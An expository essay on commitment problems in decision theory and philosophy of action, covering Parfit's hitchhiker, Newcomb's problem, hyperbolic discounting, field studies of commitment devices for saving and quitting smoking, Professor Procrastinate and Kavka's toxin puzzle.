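# Changing One's Own Future Dispositions: Willpower, Self-Modification and Cooperation Between Present and Future Selves

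## Why an agent may want to control its later choices

An agent faces a commitment problem when it would gain from being bound to do something later that it will then prefer not to do. A borrower gets better terms if the lender can count on repayment, but once she has spent the loan, she only loses by repaying it. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, and philosophers of action, who study intention and the will, have both worked on such problems. Much of their work concerns whether an agent can bind itself by acquiring a suitable disposition, a standing tendency to choose a certain way in a certain situation.

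The best-known example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A motorist breaks down at midnight in a desert and offers the only other driver a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. The motorist cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him. He knows that he would not pay, and the stranger can tell, so the motorist spends the night in the desert.

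Many later writers use a harsher version from *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this version, the traveller is running out of water and will soon die. She and the driver are both perfectly selfish, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist who is unusually good at reading faces. He will take her to town if she will give him $100 from a cash machine there.

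Once the traveller is in town, she has already been rescued, and nothing she does at the cash machine can change that. Paying would leave her $100 poorer, and in this example she faces no court, no damage to her reputation and no second meeting with the driver if she keeps the money. So a selfish traveller who chooses afresh in town does not pay. She can work this out in the desert too, so she already knows there that she will not pay. When the driver asks, her "yes" is a lie, he sees that it is, and he drives away.

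*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) sets the value of the risk of death at −$1,000,000 for the traveller. With a fare of $100, a free ride is worth $0 to her, a paid ride −$100, and staying in the desert −$1,000,000. She ends up staying in the desert, although the driver would happily have taken her for $100.

She may be unable to simply decide, there in the desert, to pay. Parfit considered this solution for his own motorist and rejected it: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." If the motorist had grounds to expect that he would pay, he could decide to do so, and he would get his lift.

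Most real people would pay, out of honesty or habit. The example leaves out honesty to test whether a purely selfish agent could also survive.

### Two sources of the problem

An agent can act against its earlier plan because its preferences shift as a temptation gets closer. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) describes someone who plans to stream one episode of a television show during a coffee break but, after watching it, prefers to watch another. In *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007), a modern Ulysses leaves the office intending to go home to dinner with Penelope. He foresees that when his friends call to him from a bar named the Sirens, he will for a while prefer the bar. Such reversals are to be expected if people give extra weight to whatever is close at hand.

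The traveller has the same preferences in the desert and in town. She wants to live and to keep her money, and she cares far more about living. While she is in the desert, her survival depends on whether she will pay, but that is no longer true once she reaches town, so she has lost her reason for paying. In the similar toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers a fortune for merely intending to drink something unpleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) classes the puzzle among "autonomous benefit cases", where an agent benefits from forming an intention but not from carrying it out.

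Both sources produce dynamic inconsistency, in which the agent prefers one plan beforehand and a different act when the time comes to act. Hinchman (2017) asks in *What on Earth Was I Thinking* why the difference between the two sources should matter so much. One answer is that they respond to different remedies.

According to Verbeek, Ulysses has reason to make up his mind before he reaches the bar because he distrusts the judgment he will have at its door. Not every foreseen change of preference calls for such distrust. Verbeek contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls repellent and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark has no reason to think that his later self will be mistaken, so he has no reason to resolve now to live without girls. The traveller is closer to Mark than to Ulysses. At the cash machine she makes no error about the value of $100 or about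 what paying would achieve, so distrust of her later judgment gives her no reason to keep to the plan.

An appeal to regret has the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a rational planner should take seriously how things will look at the end of the plan. That is a reason to avoid the second episode and the extra beer, which people tend to regret, but not a reason to avoid keeping the $100, since a selfish traveller who got away with it would look back with satisfaction.

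A remedy for one problem can also fail for the other. Ulysses can avoid hearing his friends by walking home along another street, but the traveller gains nothing by avoiding the cash machine, because that is just another way of not paying. A character that the driver can recognise as trustworthy would save her, but it would not help someone alone with a television, because nobody is predicting his behaviour and acting on the prediction. Penalties can help with both problems. If a court would fine the traveller $150 for breaking her word, paying the $100 would be cheaper, and a penalty for early withdrawal protects retirement savings in much the same way.

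Philosophers also disagree more about lapsed reasons than about temptation. In one much-discussed case, a man receives $10,000 each time he raises the electric current running through his body by a step too small to feel. If he never stops, he ends up in agony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers widely agree that a plausible account of rationality would have him resist going on, but there is no such agreement that it would have anyone drink the toxin.

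### Intention, decision and binding

The ordinary words for self-control do not clearly distinguish intentions, decisions and dispositions, which can occur separately in these cases. An intention is a plan the agent has settled on. Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, stresses that such plans are usually partial, with people settling the main thing early and filling in the rest later. A decision is the event that ends deliberation and produces an intention. A disposition need not involve either. An honest person, for example, is already inclined to repay drivers she has never met.

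Binding means making a later choice irrevocable now, or making its alternatives unavailable or subject to a penalty. The social theorist Jon Elster gave a stricter definition, which Verbeek sets out. Under it, an agent commits herself when she acts now to remove some of her later options without adding any, and when doing this is easier and less burdensome than carrying out the preferred act later without commitment. Ulysses meets the definition if he takes a route from which he cannot enter the bar.

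The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro has argued that a decision can itself be a kind of binding. Once Ulysses has really decided to go home, the bar is no longer an option for him, and his later wish for a beer has no effect on what he does. Verbeek replies that deciding would then always prevent weakness of will, and that people could never decide rationally and then do something else, which is a familiar failure. Shapiro's account explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, but what needed explaining was why he should not. The objection seems right for human beings, who do break real decisions. If it is, Ulysses needs to do more than decide to go home to make sure he stays out of the bar.

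Committing oneself is also different from being able to prove that commitment to others. An ordinary selfish driver would leave a traveller to die if she was certain to pay but could not show it, just as the driver would leave a cheat. The standard example avoids this problem because the driver can tell whether she will pay. It therefore tests only whether she can commit herself, and is a poor guide to most human bargains, where proving a commitment is a separate problem with its own difficulties.

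### Newcomb's problem and two rules of choice

The claim that a selfish traveller will not pay assumes some rule for choosing. Decision theorists mostly argue about two such rules, and they usually compare them on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and she may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before she chooses, another agent, the predictor, very reliably forecasts her choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts that she will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it forecasts that she will take both.

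Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Let *q* be the probability that the million is in the opaque box. Taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The agent cannot now affect *q*, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is correct, whichever choice she makes. Taking one box then has an expected value of *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both has an expected value of (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. If the predictor is right 99 times in 100, these values are $990,000 and $11,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor need only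 be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

Each rule has cases that count against it. In Newcomb's problem, CDT agents predictably leave with $1,000 while others leave with a million. EDT has trouble with cases in which an act is a bad sign but does no harm. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. Refusing a cigarette to avoid bad news about one's health looks foolish, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) reports what seems to be universal agreement with CDT that it is a mistake. The paper then changes the case in stages until it becomes Newcomb's problem. First the lesion affects the smoker's decision rule instead of the desire, then a predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, and the last stage is the standard problem. Anyone who rejects CDT at the last stage needs to explain at which stage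 it went wrong. One possible answer is that only in the standard problem does the forecast come from a model of this particular agent's reasoning. The main dispute is whether that should matter to a choice made after the boxes are filled.

The driver in the desert acts as the predictor, except that the traveller already knows the prediction when she chooses whether to pay. Yudkowsky explains in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that this difference defeats both rules. A CDT agent in town reasons that paying cannot cause her to be back in the desert. An EDT agent, who would have taken the single box and collected the million, reasons that she can already see she is in town, so paying would bring no further good news. Each agent foresees that she won't pay, so she cannot honestly say that she will, and she dies in the desert. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) treat paying the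 driver as equivalent to taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They also argue that both CDT and EDT agents would commit themselves to taking one box if warned in time. An agent following either rule can therefore want to control its later choices.

### How far an agent can change itself

An agent may want such control without having it. On the most pessimistic view, she can control her later choices only by arranging things in the outside world. If a rational agent must make every choice by CDT, and may not turn herself into any other kind of agent, then by definition she will not pay. Elster reached a similar result from the meaning of preference. Verbeek explains that, for Elster, preferring one thing to another just means choosing it when offered both, so nobody can choose against her preference at the time, and only an outside device can help her. Verbeek rejects this definition,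 arguing that if preferences are judgments about which option is better, a person can judge one option better and still choose another.

At the other extreme, an agent might change itself at will. Yudkowsky argued that a self-modifying agent that expects to face problems like the hitchhiker's will soon rewrite itself into one that does not regret its own rationality. That may work for a program that can edit its own code, but people change themselves more slowly. Parfit mentions forming habits, changing one's work or home, reading certain books and having children. These methods are too slow to be much use to a hitchhiker with an hour's water left.

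An intermediate view is that people can change themselves within limits. A person may be able to commit herself to accepting a trivial loss for an enormous gain, and keep that commitment, even if some outcomes are so terrible that no earlier resolve would carry her through them. On one defence of this view, the traveller has two sets of goals. Her intrinsic goals are the selfish ones she had all along. Her chosen goals start out the same, but in the desert she changes them, and from then on she aims to do as well for herself as she can without breaking her commitments. This would make her a resolute agent, one that carries out an earlier plan because it adopted the plan, without anything external binding it.

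In town the two sets of goals diverge. The traveller still wants her $100, sees that she would be better off keeping it, and feels free to do so. On this account, none of that shows that her commitment has failed. She could foresee all of it in the desert, so if it changes her mind now, she prepared badly. A clever argument might still tempt her to try not to pay. If she succeeds, she was never committed and is $100 richer, and if she fails, she pays only what she would have paid anyway. The defender replies that success is a gain only by her intrinsic goals. By her chosen goals, which she now acts on, it would be a loss.

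The reply is coherent, but a traveller who had never amended her goals could keep the money just as coherently. The account depends on the psychological claim that a person can adopt a goal because it is useful and stick to it against a desire she still feels. People do keep small, costly promises, which lends the claim some support, though habit and concern for reputation could explain much of that. The account also leaves open how far the chosen goals reach. It is unclear what a resolve to "keep the bargain" would require if the traveller learned in town that without the $100 she could not leave the country and would be tortured and killed. It is also unclear what it would require if the driver had gone back on the deal and the authorities had forced him to return for her, or if she had misheard him and he would have taken her without any promise.

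An agent may be able to make itself pay after a rescue even if paying would then be irrational. In Parfit's example, the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for himself implies that it is rational for the motorist to become trustworthy if he can, but irrational for him to pay when he gets home. But someone who cannot do what she believes to be irrational will not pay while she believes that paying is irrational. She would have to change her view of rationality as well, and Parfit suggests that this might take a hypnotist, who would also have to make her forget why she had come.

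## Predicting the later self and binding it from outside

An agent that cannot change its character can still predict what it will do and plan around the prediction. The traveller in the desert does this when she works out that she will not pay. She treats her later choice as a fact about the world, like the distance to town. Economists have mostly studied such planning in saving, temptation and procrastination, where an agent's preferences change over time.

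Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer with a fixed stock of goods to use up over a certain period. She discounts future enjoyment, giving it less weight the further off it is. Today she chooses the plan with the highest total discounted enjoyment. If she later makes a new plan for whatever is left, it will usually differ from the old one, even if her tastes and resources have turned out exactly as she expected.

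The trouble comes from giving future dates less weight the further away they are. Suppose someone looks forward to drinking champagne on 26 September. If that date matters to him because it is his birthday, its weight stays the same as it approaches, but if he gives it little weight only because it is far away, the weight will grow. His plan will last only if the weights of all future dates grow in the same proportion. If they do, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958 will choose the same division in 1957.

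### How discounting can reverse a preference

Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only way of discounting by distance that keeps every plan stable. Under it, a reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has a present value of *V* = *A* × δ^*D*, where δ is above 0 and at most 1. If δ is 0.9 and *D* is in days, each extra day of waiting reduces the value by a tenth, whether that day is tomorrow or next month. The ratio between the values of two given rewards therefore depends only on the time between them, which never changes, so the agent's preference between them doesn't change either.

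Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size *A* delayed by *D* has present value *V* = *A*/(1 + *kD*), where *k* measures how steeply the agent discounts. Value falls quickly over the first few days of delay and slowly after that. In the example used here, *k* = 1, *D* is in days, and the agent chooses between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes a day and a half later.

| Time until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | Preferred |
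|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 16.7 | 22.2 | 100 |
| 1 day | 25.0 | 28.6 | 100 |
| Half a day | 33.3 | 33.3 | Neither |
| None | 50.0 | 40.0 | 50 |

If *x* is the number of days until the smaller reward, the two values are equal when 50/(1 + *x*) = 100/(2.5 + *x*), which gives *x* = 0.5. The preference flips half a day before the 50 is due. An agent who wants to make sure she gets the 100 has to act before then, because afterwards she will prefer the 50.

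Many economists use a simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to the present. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) uses a version in which the agent multiplies a payoff in the present step by a number *b* greater than 1, and a payoff *t* steps away by δ^*t*. Dividing everything by *b* gives an equivalent form in which the present has full weight and every later payoff is multiplied by an extra factor β = 1/*b*. With δ = 1 and *b* = 3, the agent prefers the 100 until the step in which the 50 arrives, when she takes the 50 because it now counts as 150.

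### Naive and sophisticated planning

A naive agent assumes its later self will follow its current plan, while a sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. Kleinberg and colleagues show the difference with an example adapted from the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin. Suppose a report would take two hours to write on Thursday, three on Friday and four and a half on Saturday, when it is due. The writer gives an hour of work today twice the weight of an hour on a later day.

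On Thursday, writing the report that day feels like four hours of work, and writing it on Friday feels like three. A naive writer puts it off, expecting to write it on Friday. On Friday, writing it that day feels like six hours and writing it on Saturday feels like four and a half, so she puts it off again and loses most of her Saturday. A sophisticated writer sees on Thursday that if she waited, she would put the report off again on Friday. She writes it on Thursday because that feels like four hours of work, while writing it on Saturday feels like four and a half.

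She still has the bias, though. If the report were due on Friday, she would put it off on Thursday, as the naive writer would, and spend three hours on it instead of two.

Foresight can also make things worse. Suppose someone owns a bottle of wine that would be worth 4 to her today, 6 tomorrow and 10 the day after, and that she gives double weight to any pleasure available now. A naive owner compares 8 today with the 10 she expects in two days, and waits. Tomorrow the wine will feel worth 12, so she will drink it then and get 6. A sophisticated owner knows that she would drink the wine tomorrow if she waited. She compares 8 now with 6 tomorrow, drinks it today and gets only 4.

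Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this contrast is general. When a task involves only costs, a sophisticated agent's total cost is never more than *b* times the lowest possible, while a naive agent's can grow exponentially with the size of the task. When a task involves only rewards, a naive agent always gets at least 1/*b* of the best possible total, while a sophisticated agent may get an exponentially small fraction of it. These worst-case results don't show how often each kind of agent does badly in ordinary life.

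Economists describe the sophisticated agent's plan as an intrapersonal equilibrium. They treat the agent at each moment as a separate player in a game, and look for a plan in which each self responds best to the selves that follow. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou 2021) defines this formally. Let *J*(*t*, *x*; **u**) be the value that the self at time *t*, in situation *x*, puts on a plan **u**. A plan **û** is an equilibrium if, at every time and in every situation, the act it prescribes maximizes *J*, assuming all later selves follow **û**. If time runs in steps up to a last date, one can find the plan by working backwards. In the first report example, the Saturday self would write, so the Friday self would wait, so the Thursday self writes. When time is continuous, an act that lasts only an instant changes nothing, so theorists let each self control a very short interval and ask whether it could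 gain by deviating then.

No single self can gain by departing from an equilibrium, but the result may still be poor. The wine owner drinks her bottle today, although even with her bias she would rather have the 10 in two days than the 8 she feels she is getting now. Likewise, the traveller's self in town keeps the money, so nothing her self in the desert does can get her a lift. Strotz considered it irrational to stick to a plan just because it once looked best, so he did not allow for a resolute agent. He thought an agent that foresees its own disobedience must either accept it and plan around it or find a way to prevent it.

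### Binding and its costs

Strotz opened his paper with the lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses asks his crew to bind him, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The plan works because he gives the order before he hears the Sirens, and because other people control the ropes. Few everyday commitment devices are as strong. Strotz had his nine-month salary paid over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought people joined low-return savings schemes, such as Christmas clubs, for a similar reason. In a study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch (described in Giné, Karlan and Zinman 2010), 37 of 51 business students chose binding deadlines for their coursework. The deadlines improved their work, though the students did not always choose the best dates.

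People accept such limits more readily when the hardship starts later. Strotz noticed that resolutions tend to begin next month, and that the US Army attracted volunteers by letting them start with a period of leave. An American pension scheme called Save More Tomorrow used the same idea, asking employees to promise part of their future pay rises to their pensions. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin report in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* that participants' saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of their income over 40 months. Participants could have cancelled by filling in a form, but most didn't, so inertia may explain much of the increase. The scheme's designers also did not assign employees to it at random.

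Binding has drawbacks even when it works. The lost interest on a restricted account is usually small, but the loss of flexibility may be significant. Someone who has locked away her savings cannot use them to move to another city for a better job. Strotz thought people do not bind themselves more often because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will come up, and they will give something up to keep their options open.

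It is also unclear why the earlier self should get its way. Strotz compared a person's successive selves to a family of brothers, in which the eldest controls the income from an estate each year until he dies and the next takes over. An eldest brother who ties up the estate for ever does what he thinks best, but the others may reasonably object. People can also bind themselves in favour of the present, as when they borrow for a holiday and leave their later selves to repay the loan. Strotz suggested trusting a person's judgment about how to divide resources among future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. This is a reason to side with Ulysses on the day before he sails because he is then comparing two fairly distant outcomes, not because his earlier self comes first.

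Devices also have loopholes. If a bank will not release someone's savings until the balance reaches a target, she can briefly borrow the difference from a friend, withdraw everything and repay the friend. If she keeps her savings in a locked box at home, she can break it open. Banks often allow exceptions for emergencies, which a client might exploit, but without them a client with a sick child could not reach her own money. The traveller would accept any of these devices despite their flaws, but she has none in the desert. Decision theorists disagree about whether that excuses a rule of choice that leaves her there.

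### Evidence from savers and smokers

Ashraf and colleagues designed a savings account as a binding device and tested it with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Each client chose a date or a target balance and could not withdraw money until reaching it. The account paid the same 4% interest as the bank's ordinary accounts, so clients earned nothing extra by accepting the restriction.

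The researchers randomly assigned 4,001 clients to three groups. Half would get an offer to open the new account, a quarter would get a visit encouraging them to save in their existing accounts, and a quarter would get no visit. The main results cover the 1,777 clients whom surveyors found and interviewed. The bank offered the new account to 710 people, and 202 of them, or 28%, opened one.

Before the offer, surveyors asked clients to choose between 200 pesos now and a larger sum in a month, and then between similar sums in six and seven months. Some clients were impatient about the near choice and patient about the distant one, as a hyperbolic discounter would be. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. The effect among men was small and could easily have been due to chance. These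 results are modest evidence that some people know their preferences reverse and want protection from it.

After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer, including people who turned the account down, than in the group that got no visit. The difference was about 81% of the clients' original savings, but again it was significant only at the 10% level. The gain over clients who had received only encouragement was about 288 pesos and could have been chance. Compared with encouragement, the offer raised the share of clients who increased their savings at all by 5.6 percentage points, and the statistical evidence for that result was stronger.

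The account prevented withdrawals but did not require deposits, and about half of the accounts never held more than the opening 100 pesos. But clients left the money in 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date, though many of those balances may have been too small to be worth collecting. Some clients may also have wanted to keep money from relatives rather than from their later selves. Ashraf and colleagues found that married women were no more likely to open an account than single women, which counts against the simple explanation that women were keeping money from their husbands. However, most single women in the area lived with their extended families, who may also have asked for money.

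Smoking gives a cleaner test than saving, because people don't need to protect money from relatives to quit. Giné and colleagues worked with the same bank to offer smokers a contract. Smokers deposited at least 50 pesos in an account that earned no interest and could add more over six months, usually through a collector who visited every week. They then took a urine test for nicotine and its by-products. Smokers who passed got all their money back, but if they failed, the bank gave it to charity.

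Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11%) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. The bank arranged the six-month test up to four weeks ahead, so a smoker could pass by stopping for a few days. The researchers therefore relied more on a surprise test at twelve months, when no deposits were at stake. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass this test than a control group, of whom roughly 9% to 15% passed. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who did not take the test.

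The deposits probably did not produce all of this difference. In the largest of the experiment's three rounds, about 18% of the tested smokers who had refused the contract passed at twelve months, compared with about 14% of the control group. Fewer than one in ten of those offered the contract in that round had signed it. Chance may account for part of the gap. Giné and colleagues also suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more possible. Two of the three researchers disclosed in the paper that they had ties to stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online.

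Of the smokers who signed, 66% failed the six-month test and lost their deposits. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a sophisticated agent foresees when it would abandon a task and never starts it. Real smokers cannot predict with certainty whether they will quit, and one who expects a one-in-three chance of quitting might sensibly sign anyway. But the failures also fit partial naivety, in which an agent knows about its bias but underestimates it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that agents who underestimate their bias can do as badly in the worst case as fully naive ones, while those who overestimate it face a much lower limit on their losses.

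Misjudging oneself matters even more when a client sets her own penalty. *When Commitment Fails* reports on a later trial in the Philippines, in which clients agreed to save in regular instalments and chose what they would forfeit if they defaulted. Average savings rose a great deal among people offered the contract, but some clients may still have lost money. If skipping an instalment tempts a client as much as 200 pesos would, and she has set the penalty at 150, she will skip it and lose the 150. She would have been better off with a larger penalty or no contract.

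### Whether to plan around one's own failings

A sophisticated agent treats its later choices as facts. This is harder to accept when the agent could choose better. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter illustrated the difficulty in 1986 with the case of Professor Procrastinate. An editor invites him to review a book, and he is the best person for the job. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review on time, which he is able to do. But if he accepts, he will keep putting the work off and never finish it, which is the worst outcome. If he declines, the editor will find a less expert reviewer who will write it.

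Jackson and Pargetter concluded that he should decline. They gave the actualist answer, which holds that the right choice now depends on what would actually follow from it, including the agent's own later choices. Possibilists answer that he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and only his own will would stop him from following it.

If he follows the possibilists' advice, the book will not get reviewed. On the actualist answer, though, his laziness gets him out of a duty that a more diligent colleague would have. An actualist can reply that the reviewer also ought to accept and write the review, so he can still be blamed for not doing so. But then he ought to accept and write, but also ought not to accept, which critics find hard to make sense of.

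In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White takes the point of view of someone who has evidence about how he will behave. In his main example, you would like to ring your mother on Mother's Day, but judging by past calls, you will say something cruel. A kind call would be best, an email second best, and a cruel call worst. White thinks you may send the email, and defends this against several philosophers who regard such predictions as a way of evading responsibility.

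Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that "deliberation crowds out prediction". If you are deciding whether to get out of bed, the fact that you will probably stay there is no reason to do either, since you can overturn the prediction by getting up. White agrees, but points out that this covers only the choice you are making now. When you are deciding whether to phone your mother, the argument doesn't apply to what you will say once she answers, because that is a separate choice.

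Berislav Marušić objects more broadly that when it is up to you what you will do, you should decide by weighing your reasons. He argues that if you instead look for evidence of what you will do, you treat your action as if it were not up to you. White replies that you can believe no decision you make now will settle how you speak later, and still accept that you will be the one speaking and will be to blame. This seems right, since a smoker who throws away his cigarettes because he expects to weaken isn't denying that he would be the one smoking.

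White thinks some uses of self-prediction are evasive. He imagines Pierre, whose friend has trusted him with an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly let this one out some day, so he tells it now, while it will get a good laugh. Someone who simply maximised expected value might approve, because if the friend is going to be betrayed anyway, a betrayal that amuses people seems better than one that doesn't. White objects that Pierre is using his own disloyalty as an opportunity.

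To separate this case from the phone call, White compares the best course, the second-best course and the failure the agent predicts. A reason for taking the second-best course counts only if it does not also favour that course over the best one. He calls this an anti-opportunism constraint. Sparing your mother's feelings passes the test, because a kind call would spare them too. The laugh fails it, because it was a reason against keeping the secret, and loyalty had already outweighed it.

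The constraint lets Professor Procrastinate decline so that the book gets a review, but not so that he can save the hours he would have spent starting it. This greatly weakens the complaint that actualism rewards laziness. It won't satisfy someone who judges acts only by their results, since the constraint can forbid the better of two bad outcomes. White accepts that consequence, and adds that the constraint would rule nothing out if every reason came down to a single value, such as total happiness, though he finds that view implausible.

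White is less sure about Patty, a smoker who is trying to quit but keeps a nearly full packet because she will probably relapse and does not want to waste $10. The constraint does not exclude her reason, since saving money is compatible with quitting. But keeping the packet makes a relapse more likely. White suggests that an agent should prefer the plan with the best hope of success over one that reduces the losses from failure. Comparing expected values might lead to the same conclusion here, since even a slightly better chance of quitting could be worth more than $10.

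Professor Procrastinate, too, might do better to find a way to make himself finish. He could accept the invitation and give the editor a deposit that he will lose if the review is late. If the deposit is large enough, he will write the review, and actualists and possibilists can agree that he should accept. If he misjudges himself and sets the deposit too low, he will lose the money and still not write the review.

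## Whether one can intend what one will have no reason to do

A deposit would work on Professor Procrastinate because it gives him a new reason to write. In *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), Kavka describes a case in which the agent must form an intention without arranging any new reason to act on it. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, whose accuracy you don't doubt, will check for the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account by 10 a.m. if the scanner finds the intention. You are then free to change your mind.

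The contract forbids the obvious ways of making sure you will drink. You may not promise someone else to drink, sign a contract that gives your wealth to a political party you dislike if you don't, or hire someone to kill you if you don't. You also may not hire a hypnotist or arrange to forget the important facts.

You cannot earn the money by planning to form the intention to drink and then change your mind after midnight, because if that is your plan, you do not intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, you intend to intend. Nor does the money give you a reason to drink, even if a million dollars is well worth a day's illness, because by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, whatever you do with the vial. The case would be more like Newcomb's problem if you found that earlier winners were the ones who went on to drink, but you are the first person to get the offer.

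Kavka concluded that you cannot form the intention, or would find it extremely hard. He thought that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, and not orders you could give yourself when the clock reaches midnight. People therefore cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like.

### The argument in steps

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, reconstructs the argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

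1. Nothing you do tomorrow afternoon will affect whether you have won the money.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink it, which is the pain.
4. You know all this tonight.
5. You cannot intend to do something that you rightly believe you will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
6. So you cannot intend tonight to drink the toxin.
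7. So you cannot win the money.

Philosophers who think an ordinary person could win usually reject step 2, arguing that she would have a reason to drink. Others reject step 5 as too sweeping but still think most people would fail.

### The linking principle

Step 5 could mean that such an intention is impossible or only that it is irrational. Bratman defends a principle about rationality, the linking principle. As Holton (2009) summarizes it in *Strength of Will*, a set of course notes, you should not form an intention that you now believe you should rationally revise at the time of action.

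The full version concerns an agent who deliberates and rationally settles on doing something later if a certain condition holds, and who expects to have rational control at that time over whether she does it. According to the principle, she will not believe, when she forms the intention, that she should drop it and do something else if the condition holds. The control requirement excludes cases like Ulysses at the mast, whose later self has no choice to make.

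If you think tonight that you ought to leave the vial alone tomorrow, the linking principle rules out intending to drink it. On what Holton calls the standard view, whether you ought to leave it alone depends on how you will rank your options tomorrow, and you will then prefer being well to being ill. Someone who accepts both the standard view and the linking principle is a sophisticated agent, and will not intend to drink. But she also cannot resolve to stop after one episode of a television show if she knows she will want another.

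A resolute agent accepts the linking principle but ranks tomorrow's options as she ranked them when she made her plan. She can then intend to drink, because she thinks she should still drink when the time comes. Holton notes the worry that this leaves her too little to decide at the time of action. Bratman takes a middle course by appealing to regret, which supports the television viewer's plan but not the plan to drink, because someone who drank the toxin would be ill and no richer than if she had not. She should therefore expect to drop the intention, so under the linking principle she should not form it.

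### Why most people would fail

A stronger claim is that most people could not form the intention even irrationally. On one explanation, people can form intentions only for reasons that favour the act itself, and the million dollars is a reason only for intending. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, doubts this explanation because people can form intentions for the sake of having them. Someone torn between two holidays may settle on one tonight just to stop thinking about it and get on with her work. But she also has reasons to go on the holiday she chooses, so her case does not count against step 5.

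Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, tests step 5 with a far-fetched character called Ted. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-fatal liquid toxin near him, by mistake or in his sleep if necessary. Ted also never loses an intention unless he deliberately gives it up, which he would need a reason to do. When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he will drink the toxin anyway, so he might as well intend to, and he decides to stir it into a milk shake. He will have no reason to drink it, but no reason to give up the intention either, because he would be ill in any case. If Ted can win the money, a person can sometimes intend what she believes she will have no reason to do.

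Ted expects to drink the toxin, but most people in his place would not expect to. According to Rudy-Hiller, Mele concluded that you cannot intend to do something if you are convinced that you won't even try. Parfit similarly remarked that he could not decide to do what he knew he would not do. Mele's conclusion explains why ordinary people fail to form the intention, since they are sure that they will leave the vial alone once the money has been won or lost.

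Rudy-Hiller accepts that Ted could win but looks for an explanation in people's motives. A normative reason justifies an act, while a motivating reason is whatever state of mind moves someone to do it, justified or not. A smoker who thinks she should never smoke again can still intend to buy cigarettes in the morning, because her craving will move her to do it. Rudy-Hiller proposes that you cannot intend to do something if you believe you will have no motivating reason that could explain your doing it intentionally. Most people would believe this about drinking the toxin, but Ted would not, because his intention will still be there the next day and will itself move him to drink.

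But Rudy-Hiller also allows that ordinary people sometimes do things merely because they have decided to. A stubborn person who expected to do this tomorrow would expect to have a motive for drinking, so the principle would not rule out her intending to drink. Most people expect to give up the intention once they have the money. The principle therefore explains their failure to intend to drink only when combined with a prediction about how long the intention would last.

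### Promising oneself

Kavka mentions an unusual sort of person who might win the money, though he stipulates that you are not one. She takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself. If she promises herself tonight that she will drink the toxin, her pride will give her a reason to drink it tomorrow. Step 2 is therefore false in her case, and she can form the intention in the ordinary way.

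Levy considers the argument that everyone has a reason to drink because, in forming the intention, you made yourself a promise that you are now obliged to keep. Levy replies that this obligation could not be a moral one. You made the promise only to get rich, it did not concern anyone else's welfare, and by the afternoon it has already served its purpose. At most you have a practical obligation to look after your own interests, and you would now do that better by not drinking.

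Promises to oneself are also easier to escape than promises to other people. The traveller cannot release herself from her promise to the driver, but someone who has promised only herself that she will drink from the vial can release herself, and she would have good reason to once the money is in the bank.

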